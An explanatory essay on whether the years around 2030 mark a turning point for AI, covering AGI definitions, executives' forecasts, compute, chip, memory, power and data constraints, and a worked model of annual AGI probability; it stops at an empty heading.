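# Whether the years around 2030 are a turning point for AI, and how to prepare for one

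## What would it mean for AI to cross a threshold around 2030?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which make many of the most capable AI models, are trying to build it, and many forecasts place its arrival near 2030. A related term, transformative AI, covers any AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, whatever its abilities. Someone who calls the years around 2030 a threshold may mean that AGI will arrive then, that transformative AI will, or that AI progress will speed up or slow down. People often treat an argument for one of these claims as support for all three.

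### Capability, impact and timing

The capability claim is that AI will match people at nearly all cognitive work. The impact claim is that the economy and institutions will change at unusual speed. A person can accept the first and still reject the second. Suppose the capability claim comes true in 2030, and a model checks prescriptions more accurately than any hospital pharmacist. If the law still requires a licensed person to sign each one, the hospital may employ as many pharmacists in 2032 as in 2029.

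AI could also cause upheaval without reaching AGI. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that systems short of AGI could be enough to speed up AI research, robotics and science. It adds that a single invention, such as nuclear weapons, can change the course of history. On that view, a model that is superhuman at chemistry but unable to run an office might cause more upheaval than one that is competent at a wide range of tasks.

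The timing claim is the easiest to misread because it allows two outcomes. Progress depends on spending, computing power and research staff, and 80,000 Hours holds that these cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. So by roughly then, either AI can sustain its own progress or progress slows markedly. The essay puts the decisive years at 2028 to 2032. Someone who is sure AI will disappoint can accept this claim and expect the slowdown. By contrast, Ege Erdil, who wrote what the essay calls probably the most influential case against near-term AGI, expects AI to transform society, but over decades. Steady improvement at today's pace well into the 2030s, without reaching AGI, would count against the timing claim.

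Even one person's claims can point to different dates. Nairametrics reported that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, wrote in July 2026 that the impact of AGI would be perhaps ten times that of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. In February he had said the change would take a decade rather than a century, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026). If AGI came in 2029, then, most of the change he has in mind would fall in the 2030s. Taken literally, ten times the impact in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year, and it is hard to say which statistic would show that. The figure conveys how large he thinks the impact will be, but no one could check it as a forecast.

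### How developers build and run a model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Developers first train a network, adjusting the parameters until the outputs are good, and then run the finished model for users. Both steps use computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. 80,000 Hours describes a future training run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP as roughly a thousand times larger than the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which implies about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so analysts also speak of effective compute. A developer who doubles the compute and halves the operations needed for a given result has four times as much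 effective compute.

The difference between training a model and running it matters for the impact claim. A company pays the large cost of training a model once and can then run millions of copies at the same time, whereas no employer can copy a skilled worker.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts missing pieces of text. Software compares each prediction with the real text and shifts the parameters slightly towards a better answer, repeating this over trillions of pieces of data. The result has broad knowledge but is erratic to use. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to favour whatever scored well. The score can come from human raters, which is how the first useful chatbots came about, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

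Automatic checking produced a large jump in scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of science questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets developers compare models. People with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer the GPQA Diamond questions, while outsiders mostly cannot, even with half an hour of web searching. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, and in late 2024 it scored 70%, about the level of the specialists, according to 80,000 Hours. Such models also improve when they use more compute on each question, so part of the gain comes from running a model for longer.

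Reinforcement learning of this sort works best on tasks where software can check the answer, and benchmarks also rely on such tasks. Scores therefore tend to rise fastest in mathematics and coding. The capability claim also covers much work that nobody can grade quickly, such as deciding what a company should build next, and a high benchmark score is weaker evidence of ability at such work.

An agent is a model with a memory and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It makes a plan, takes an action, reads the result, revises the plan and continues until it reaches the goal or stops. Its success on long tasks depends heavily on its reliability at each step. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes about 12% of its attempts without an error. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82%. A modest improvement in the underlying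 model can therefore turn a nearly useless agent into a useful one, which is one reason impressions of AI progress change more abruptly than the measurements do.

### Definitions of AGI, and how they move the date

According to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. 80,000 Hours defines it as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Demis Hassabis says AGI must have every cognitive capability humans have, including the ability to invent new scientific hypotheses, as he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025). He later proposed what he calls the Einstein test, which checks whether a system trained only on knowledge from before 1911 arrives at general relativity.

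Ability tests that require "most" and those that require "all" set very different thresholds. Suppose a system writes most of the world's software, contracts and market reports, but cannot stay on track in any project longer than a month and has never produced an original idea. It might well pass OpenAI's test, depending on whether economic value is counted by tasks or by wages, and whether physical work is included. It would probably fail the 80,000 Hours test, since long projects are a large part of professional work, and it would fall far short of Hassabis's.

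Predicted dates for AGI depend heavily on how it is defined, as an exchange in January 2026 shows. Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had wished some weeks earlier that everyone could agree AGI had already "whooshed by". *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), reproduces Hassabis's reply that AGI should not become a marketing term, that current systems were nowhere near it, and that it was five to ten years away. Altman was ready to put AGI in the past, while Hassabis put it between 2031 and 2036. Both men knew much the same models, so most of the difference comes from the definition. Altman's own definition also seems to shift. By August he no longer put AGI in the past but expected a system he would call AGI before the end of 2026, and, according to Infobae, he tied the term to a model's ability to invent new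 things, which OpenAI's definition does not mention.

Hassabis has said that his definition has never changed, and his statements about its cognitive part have been consistent. In January 2026, however, he added physical intelligence, the kind that athletes have, and said that robotics was still far off. Mint's October profile of him, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, mentions only the full cognitive range of the human brain. If he has dropped the physical part, his forecast has recently shortened partly because the target is easier.

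### Who names the date

The heads of the three companies have given many dates for several different milestones. According to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*, Altman said in New Delhi in February 2026 that early versions of superintelligence (AI that would outdo even leading scientists and chief executives) might be "only a couple of years away". The table converts this and other statements into calendar years.

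| Speaker and month | What would arrive | Implied date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AGI, with physical skills | 2031–2036 | Marcus |
| Hassabis, June 2026 | AGI | 2029–2031 | Marcus |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028–2029 | Mint |
| Altman, February 2026 | Early superintelligence | About 2028 | Hindustan Times |
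| Altman, August 2026 | A system he would call AGI | By the end of 2026 | Infobae |
| Amodei, January 2025 | "Powerful capabilities" | 2027–2028 | 80,000 Hours |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI better than people at essentially everything | Within "a few years" | 80,000 Hours |

Only Hassabis named 2030 outright. In June he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year", and four months later he had moved to an earlier date. 2030 is now towards the late end of what these three men expect. Hassabis's dates have also moved from 2028–2030 to the mid-2030s, then earlier again, within two years. Either his view changed by several years or the figures were never precise, so it would be a mistake to rely on any one of them.

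People tend to leave out the hedges when they repeat these statements. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made his claim of January 2026 conditional on the exponential trend continuing. Altman said of his own timeline, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration", according to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026). In July he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026), but he gave no way to test this. "Singularity" usually means a point beyond which AI advances too fast for people to foresee the results. At a conference on 1 December he made a narrower prediction, that the acceleration would continue through 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

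All three have reasons to favour early dates. OpenAI expects to spend about $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to a Financial Times figure cited by Financial Express. Investors are more likely to cover that gap if they believe AGI is close. Futurism made the same point about Altman's claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, noting that it suited a business that needs ever more money and computing resources. Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind day to day, but he leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in 2026, as Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports.

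Money is not the only reason AI leaders might stress short timelines. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Amodei wants new policy, and a short timeline strengthens his case for acting quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who needs a whole day to say hello. Quartz read an earlier essay of his, which warns of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as partly a threat assessment and partly a statement of his company's position.

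None of this shows that the dates are wrong. The 80,000 Hours essay argues that the company heads are too optimistic but concedes that 2026 proved them at least partly right. 80,000 Hours steers people into careers in AI risk, so it isn't neutral either. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's methods, agrees with what Hassabis said in January 2026, including his definition of AGI, but rejects Hassabis's June forecast of 2030 plus or minus a year. Marcus expects no AGI this decade, and many other experts also expect a longer wait. The sensible course is to treat a chief executive's date as weak evidence and look for reasons that don't depend on who is speaking.

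Governments use 2030 differently, as a planning horizon. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes several possible futures without predicting any of them. Financial Express gives the usual reason for such a horizon, that 2030 is near enough to affect decisions today and far enough off to leave several outcomes open. A planner would have picked the end of the decade for that reason, whatever the state of AI.

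Forecasts also cluster around round numbers. In 2025, "about five years" and "by 2030" meant the same thing, but "by 2030" made a better headline. When people with very different starting points all say 2030, some of the agreement is a coincidence of the calendar, and some of it hides disagreement about what is expected to happen. The 80,000 Hours window of 2028 to 2032 better reflects how precise such a forecast can be. It is also based on limits to how long the supply of chips, electricity, money and researchers can keep growing at its present rate, rather than on confidence in a particular laboratory.

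## Can the growth in computing power last until 2030?

Computing power for AI can probably keep growing at close to its recent pace until about 2028, after which growth is likely to slow. AI companies have been growing faster than the industries that supply them, which can continue only until they are buying most of what those industries produce. How sharply growth slows depends on how quickly the makers of chips, memory and chip-making machines can expand, and on whether AI earns enough to pay for more computing power.

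### How fast compute is growing

Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on a dataset of more than 500 machines, training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Data on the leading companies' models has been scarce since early 2025, so growth since then is uncertain.

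The world's total stock of AI chips has grown more slowly. Analysts measure it in H100 equivalents, named after a 2022 chip from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI cautions that they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, appear in the sales figures.

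| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Total AI computing capacity | 3.3× | Since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | About 3.3× (doubles every seven months) | Since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| AI computing capacity sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
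| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | To late 2026 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | To late 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | 2025, with similar plans for 2026 | Epoch AI |

Frontier training compute has grown faster than the stock of chips because each record training run uses a larger share of the world's chips than the last, and that share cannot keep growing indefinitely.

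### Epoch's two studies of 2030

In 2024 Epoch estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by 2030: electricity, chip production, training data and the delays in moving data between chips. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, returned to the question, this time by extending existing trends to 2030 and looking for reasons each might break. It projected training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP, which would have taken the largest AI cluster of 2020 more than 3,000 years. That is 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take just under four years if compute grew fourfold a year. The report found no single compelling argument that growth would stop before 2030.

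Google DeepMind, which commissioned the 2025 study, spends heavily on scaling and has an interest in hearing that it will last. Epoch says the conclusions are its own, and much of its data is public. I worry less about the figures than about the burden of proof, because the researchers treated continued growth as the default and asked for a strong argument against it. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the study, defends this choice by arguing that extrapolation has been a strong baseline for the past decade.

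The forecast also depends on how fast the total stock of chips grows. Epoch AI expected the stock to grow 2.3-fold a year and frontier training runs to grow four- to fivefold. Training runs can grow faster than the stock because one frontier run used only about 2.5% of it in 2025. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the stock 2.3-fold, a single run would need about 70% of the world's leading AI chips by 2030, more than any company could plausibly obtain. If the stock instead triples every year, as it did in 2025, the share would be about 19%, which would be feasible but very expensive. In the latest year, capacity grew 2.6-fold.

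Developers have also lost longer training runs as a source of growth. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an Epoch estimate that 40% of the growth in training compute comes from more chips, 33% from longer training runs and 27% from better chips. Frontier runs now seem to have settled at around two months. A developer who trains for much longer risks losing to a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms.

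### Money

Epoch estimates that a cluster able to train a model using 10²⁹ FLOP would cost between $100 billion and $200 billion. Developing any one model would cost far less, in the billions, because the owner uses the same chips for other work over several years, but someone still has to pay for the whole cluster up front.

The largest cloud companies have so far been able to cover their capital spending with the cash from their businesses. In an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Isabel Juniewicz projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings, so growth would depend more on the confidence of lenders and investors.

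AI developers have eased this limit by taking a growing share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If the world's compute grows only 2.6-fold a year, they would reach 80% early in 2029.

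From then on, their compute could not grow much faster than the world's. Even with better chips, keeping up fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Total AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or 7% to 8% of today's world output. Josh You concludes that the scaling of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". He doesn't expect a sudden stop, because companies that held their spending steady would still add new, better chips every year.

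Revenue could help pay for continued growth in computing power. 80,000 Hours puts frontier AI revenue at about $100 billion a year, after more than four years of at least threefold annual growth. A few more years of growth at that rate would cover the cost.

### Advanced chips and lithography machines

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. Until recently, TSMC used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phone chips, so AI chip production could grow much faster than total chip production by displacing them. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI now takes around half of the most advanced capacity. That share can double only once more, after which growth depends on how fast TSMC can build factories.

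Those factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours essay, thinks that even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. He draws on remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel and on a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI timelines. The figure is an informed guess about how much one company could produce three years from now, and a modest error in it would change the outlook considerably.

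Better chips partly make up for the shortfall in the number of chips. Performance per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI. Part of the gain came from less precise arithmetic, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little more to gain this way. Other improvements have more room left, and Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis in which AI hardware could still improve at least 50-fold.

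### Memory

A chip that runs a large model has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips must read all of them each time it generates the next token (a word or part of a word), which takes about 0.9 milliseconds. The rack serves hundreds of users with each read, but it also has to read stored data about each user's text so far, and longer texts have more of this data. Agents that work through large programs or long documents therefore put the heaviest load on memory.

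AI chips need a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory, most of which is made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI judged that its supply was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. A Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the largest he had seen in 25 years in the industry. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

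Memory makers can switch production from other products to memory for AI, and the AI boom has already pushed up memory prices for phones, cars and games consoles. By one measure, memory is keeping up with computing power. The combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips, or how fast they can read data, is growing 4.1-fold a year, while their computing power is growing 3.4-fold.

### Whether there is already a shortage

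In their compute-crunch analysis for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla calculated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. They checked their model against 111 real test runs and lowered its estimates to match. At the end of 2025, the chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, with the lower figure for very long inputs. They estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

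These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether a shortage has begun. The growth rates are more informative. Supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples each year. At those rates, even a tenfold surplus would vanish in a little over two years. The demand figures are rough, because they rest on token counts from Google and other providers and on a guess at what demand would be if software engineers everywhere used AI as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that process those tokens are, and a small model needs far less compute per token.

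The supply of computing power seems to have been tight already in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free compute for other uses, according to Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*. Efficiency gains ease the shortage somewhat. In November, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

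A shortage could slow training if companies moved chips from training to serving paying customers, but Epoch's 2025 study gives a reason to think they won't. A better-trained model needs less compute to produce an answer of the same quality, so a company gets the most from its chips by splitting them fairly evenly between training models and running them.

### Electricity

A leading AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable with New York state's peak demand. Chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, but companies are adding them fast enough that total power use still rises. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run will need about 10 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, one of the biggest so far, has a capacity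 of about 1.1 gigawatts.

AI's demand for electricity is manageable worldwide. Epoch projects that AI will use between 1.2% and 2.4% of the world's electricity in 2030. The strain is greater in countries with many data centres. 80,000 Hours expects AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40%. The United States would have to build many power plants in two years, and regulation or a lack of skilled workers could prevent it.

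Electricity supply is easier to expand than chip production. Developers can install solar panels with batteries, or gas generators that bypass the grid. They can also spread a training run across several sites, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model. Power is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could afford two or three times the usual price. Epoch AI considers a power bottleneck unlikely before 2028 and thinks developers could solve one after that.

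### Training data

The datasets used to train language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, while the supply of public human writing grows far more slowly. Epoch AI estimates the supply at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens. That is enough to last until at least 2027, but a frontier training run could use all of it before 2030.

Images, video and audio might expand the stock tenfold or more, if training on them improves the abilities that developers care about. Synthetic data, which models generate, looks more promising. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, then train the next model on only the solutions that reach the right answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used perhaps tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers to generate trillions of tokens of training data for its reasoning model R1.

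This method eases the shortage of data but needs more compute, because the model has to produce every attempt, including the failures. In fields such as business strategy, where software cannot check the answers, developers can use another model to judge them, but that model may make mistakes. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to stop the growth of compute before 2030, though it may affect which skills the extra compute improves.

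### Researchers

Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about tenfold every two years, or threefold a year. Training compute is also growing fourfold a year, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. But each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so steady progress requires a growing research workforce.

80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. At that pace it would have about 50,000 by 2030. Not all of these employees do research, but the research workforce may need to double every one to three years. The supply of able people cannot keep up with that for long. Todd expects hiring to keep pace until the end of the decade and to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can do the researchers' work by then.

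Slower growth in compute would also hold the researchers back, because they need chips to test their ideas. Todd estimates that if growth in both compute and staff slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

### After 2029

Todd's estimate for the years after 2029 combines the 20% growth in chip production with a 30% annual gain in chip efficiency. Compute would then grow about 1.56-fold a year (1.2 × 1.3), compared with roughly threefold now. A tenfold increase, which takes about two years at the present rate, would take more than five.

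The 30% figure may be too low. It matches the historical gain in performance per dollar, but performance per chip is arguably the better guide when factory output, rather than budgets, limits growth. According to Epoch AI, performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015, which would bring total growth to about 1.9-fold. Some of that gain came from using less precise arithmetic, which has little left to offer, so the true figure may lie between 30% and 60%.

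The slowdown would also be gradual, because chips made in earlier years keep working. Suppose the stock triples in 2029, annual production then grows 1.56-fold a year, and no chips wear out. The stock would roughly double in 2030, then grow 1.8-fold in 2031 and 1.7-fold in 2032. Even so, compute would be growing much more slowly by the early 2030s, which is one reason to think the chance of reaching AGI in any given year would then fall.

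The main objection is that an industry earning trillions of dollars would pay to remove these limits. 80,000 Hours points out that TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years, or about $30 billion a year. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion, so the buyers could finance a much larger expansion than TSMC has attempted. The objection is convincing for electricity, which developers can get from several sources if they pay enough. It is weaker for lithography, where one company, ASML, would have to expand along with its suppliers. ASML and TSMC would also have to start well before the demand arrived, and they would bear much of the loss if it never did.

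Growth could also stall earlier. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories there and halt the supply of new AI chips. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%, though that estimate is now old. Developers could keep using their existing chips, and new factories in the United States might restore some supply within a couple of years. A recession or a loss of investor confidence would take longer to affect growth, because by 2025 companies had already committed money to the clusters they expected to need until about 2028. A fall in investment would mainly affect the larger clusters planned for after that.

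## Why would the chance of a transition be highest around 2030?

AI progress depends on growth in computing power and in the number of people doing AI research. Both are now growing unusually fast, and neither can keep up that pace much beyond 2030. If AGI is more likely to arrive while both are growing quickly, the chance that it arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived before, should peak around 2030 and fall afterwards.

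In the 80,000 Hours essay, Benjamin Todd suggests that AGI is more likely to arrive in the next five years than in the five after that, because developers will probably increase their inputs by a much smaller percentage in the second period. People who don't know when AGI will come often assume that the two periods are about equally likely.

### Why growth matters more than size

Limits on chips and skilled people give good reason to expect slower growth. It is harder to show that slower growth would lower the chance of AGI arriving in a given year. The world will have far more AI chips in 2033 than in 2027, even if the stock is growing slowly by then, so it may seem odd that AGI would be less likely to arrive in 2033.

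The reason is how AI performance responds to compute. According to 80,000 Hours, each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady gain across many tasks. OpenAI, for example, built a coding model that could solve simple problems, then trained versions with up to 100,000 times more compute, which solved progressively harder problems as compute increased. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws.

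Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP improves AI about as much as going from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, although the second step takes ten times as much extra compute. On this view, the pace of progress depends on the growth rate of compute, because that determines how often developers can increase it tenfold. But the evidence for this comes from benchmark scores, and a steady rise in scores doesn't show how far away AGI is.

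### Earlier versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this timing in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He had once thought it unreasonable to concentrate so much probability on a single decade, because people tend to believe their own time is special. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty was about how many factors of ten in effective compute a transition would take, rather than how many years. At its fastest, Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 factors of ten per decade. Aschenbrenner expected AI to gain more than ten factors of ten in the 2020s.

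Much of that gain can happen only once, which is why Aschenbrenner summed up his conclusion as "this decade or bust". A million dollars used to be an outrageous price for a model, and he expected clusters costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade. After that, he argued, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 2% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 116 years.

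Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, reached the same conclusion despite being more sceptical of early dates than Aschenbrenner, who thought the field was on course for AGI by 2027. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human office worker by 2032. He expected the annual chance of AGI to collapse after 2030, because compute could not keep growing fourfold a year and researchers would already have found the easier improvements in algorithms. He called this a "bust", but acknowledged that he was exaggerating and meant a lower probability per year.

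An older forecast had a similar shape but a later peak. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). These figures imply an annual chance of about 4% from 2030 to 2036, 6% from then until 2040, and 2% in the 2040s. Cotra expected the annual chance to fall after an unsustainable boom in spending on training ran out, which she thought would happen in the 2040s or 2050s. The reasoning has changed little since, but the slowdown is now expected much earlier, so the forecast of a peak around 2030 is only as reliable as current estimates of when growth in compute must slow.

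### A worked example

Suppose AGI needs more compute than developers have today, but nobody knows how much more. It might need only slightly more or as much as a million times more, and the requirement is equally likely to fall in each of the six factors of ten in that range.

If compute triples every year for four years, it grows 81-fold, or 1.9 factors of ten. The chance that AGI arrives in those years is 1.9 ÷ 6, or 32%. If compute then grows 1.56-fold a year, as Todd's estimates for chip production and efficiency imply, it grows about sixfold in the next four years. That is 0.77 factors of ten, which adds 13 percentage points to the chance.

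The table shows the resulting annual chances, with 2026 to 2029 as the fast years. In the "sudden" column, annual compute growth drops straight to 1.56-fold in 2030. The "gradual" column accounts for older chips staying in use, so compute roughly doubles in 2030 and then grows 1.8-fold, 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold in the next three years.

| Year | Annual chance, sudden slowdown | Annual chance, gradual slowdown |
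|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2027 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 2028 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2029 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 2030 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 2031 | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| 2032 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 2033 | 5.5% | 6.5% |

If the slowdown is gradual, the total chance for 2030 to 2033 is 17% rather than 13%, and the peak is flatter. Uncertainty about when the slowdown will start would flatten it further.

The annual chance of AGI rises before 2030 even though compute grows at a constant rate, because each year without AGI rules out some of the smaller amounts of compute that might have been enough and makes the remaining amounts more likely. For the same reason, the chance rises slowly again after a sudden slowdown in growth, and by 2042 it would pass its 2029 level. That late rise is an artefact of assuming that a million times today's compute is certain to be enough. Someone who thinks compute alone may never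 be enough would expect a much smaller rise.

### How well the peak survives other assumptions

A wider range lowers the probabilities, and a narrower one raises them. If the range spans four factors of ten instead of six, the chance of a transition is 48% in the fast years and 19% in the next four. If it spans twelve, the chances are 16% and 6%. The chance is always about two and a half times as high in the fast years, because that ratio depends only on the two growth rates.

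The pattern changes if the range starts further away. Suppose someone is sure that a hundredfold increase will not be enough, and spreads the probability evenly from two to eight factors of ten. The chance of a transition is then zero during the fast years and 11% over the next four. The argument therefore depends on AGI possibly being quite close, which evidence about the supply of chips cannot establish.

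Better algorithms can also keep the annual chance of a transition high after growth in compute slows. If compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, effective compute grows ninefold. With a range of twelve factors of ten in effective compute, the chance of a transition during the fast years is again 32%. If growth in compute then slows suddenly but algorithmic progress doesn't, the chance over the next four years is 22%. The annual chance falls from 10% to 8% in 2030 and is back above its 2029 level by 2033, so the peak almost disappears. It returns in full only if algorithmic progress slows as sharply as growth in compute.

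Algorithmic progress will probably slow too, once extra researchers and chips for experiments are harder to get. Aschenbrenner thinks most of the best scientists and engineers will already be working on AI by then, but he also calls algorithmic progress the hardest part to predict. An earlier forecast supports his caution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's original model was close on spending and the price of compute, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to about a 14-fold improvement, and 200% to about 59,000-fold.

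AGI might also require a new idea, which more compute alone wouldn't provide. 80,000 Hours (2025), in an article on the case against its own view, cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that current methods have a fatal flaw and that the field needs new ideas. Suppose AGI needs both enough compute and one such idea, and researchers have a 10% chance of finding the idea each year, however fast compute grows. That rate roughly fits Todd's observation that fundamental advances, such as deep learning, happen about once a decade. In the six-factor example, the chance of AGI is then 11% over the fast years and nearly 15% over the next four. AGI is more likely after the slowdown because researchers have had more time to find the idea.

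Todd answers that new ideas also depend on money and people. Researchers can tell when a method is reaching its limits, and they start looking for another. They have found a new source of progress every year or two, first by training models to reason with reinforcement learning and then by turning those models into agents. If ideas come from growing effort, they should also arrive more slowly once that growth slows. His evidence is good for advances of this size, but there have been too few fundamental advances to tell whether they follow the same pattern.

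AI could also take over the work of scarce researchers. If algorithmic efficiency then rose ninefold a year instead of threefold, the chance of a transition in the four years after 2029 would be 38% in the twelve-factor version, higher than in the four years before. Todd allows for this, since he expects the annual chance to fall substantially only if AI that can contribute to AI research has not arrived by 2028 to 2032.

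Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extended a trend in AI performance and found that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially about four years later. Its author was wary of extending the trend that far, and expected growth in compute to begin slowing at around the same time. A delay of a year or two in either could decide whether the automation arrives before the slowdown.

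### Todd's three futures

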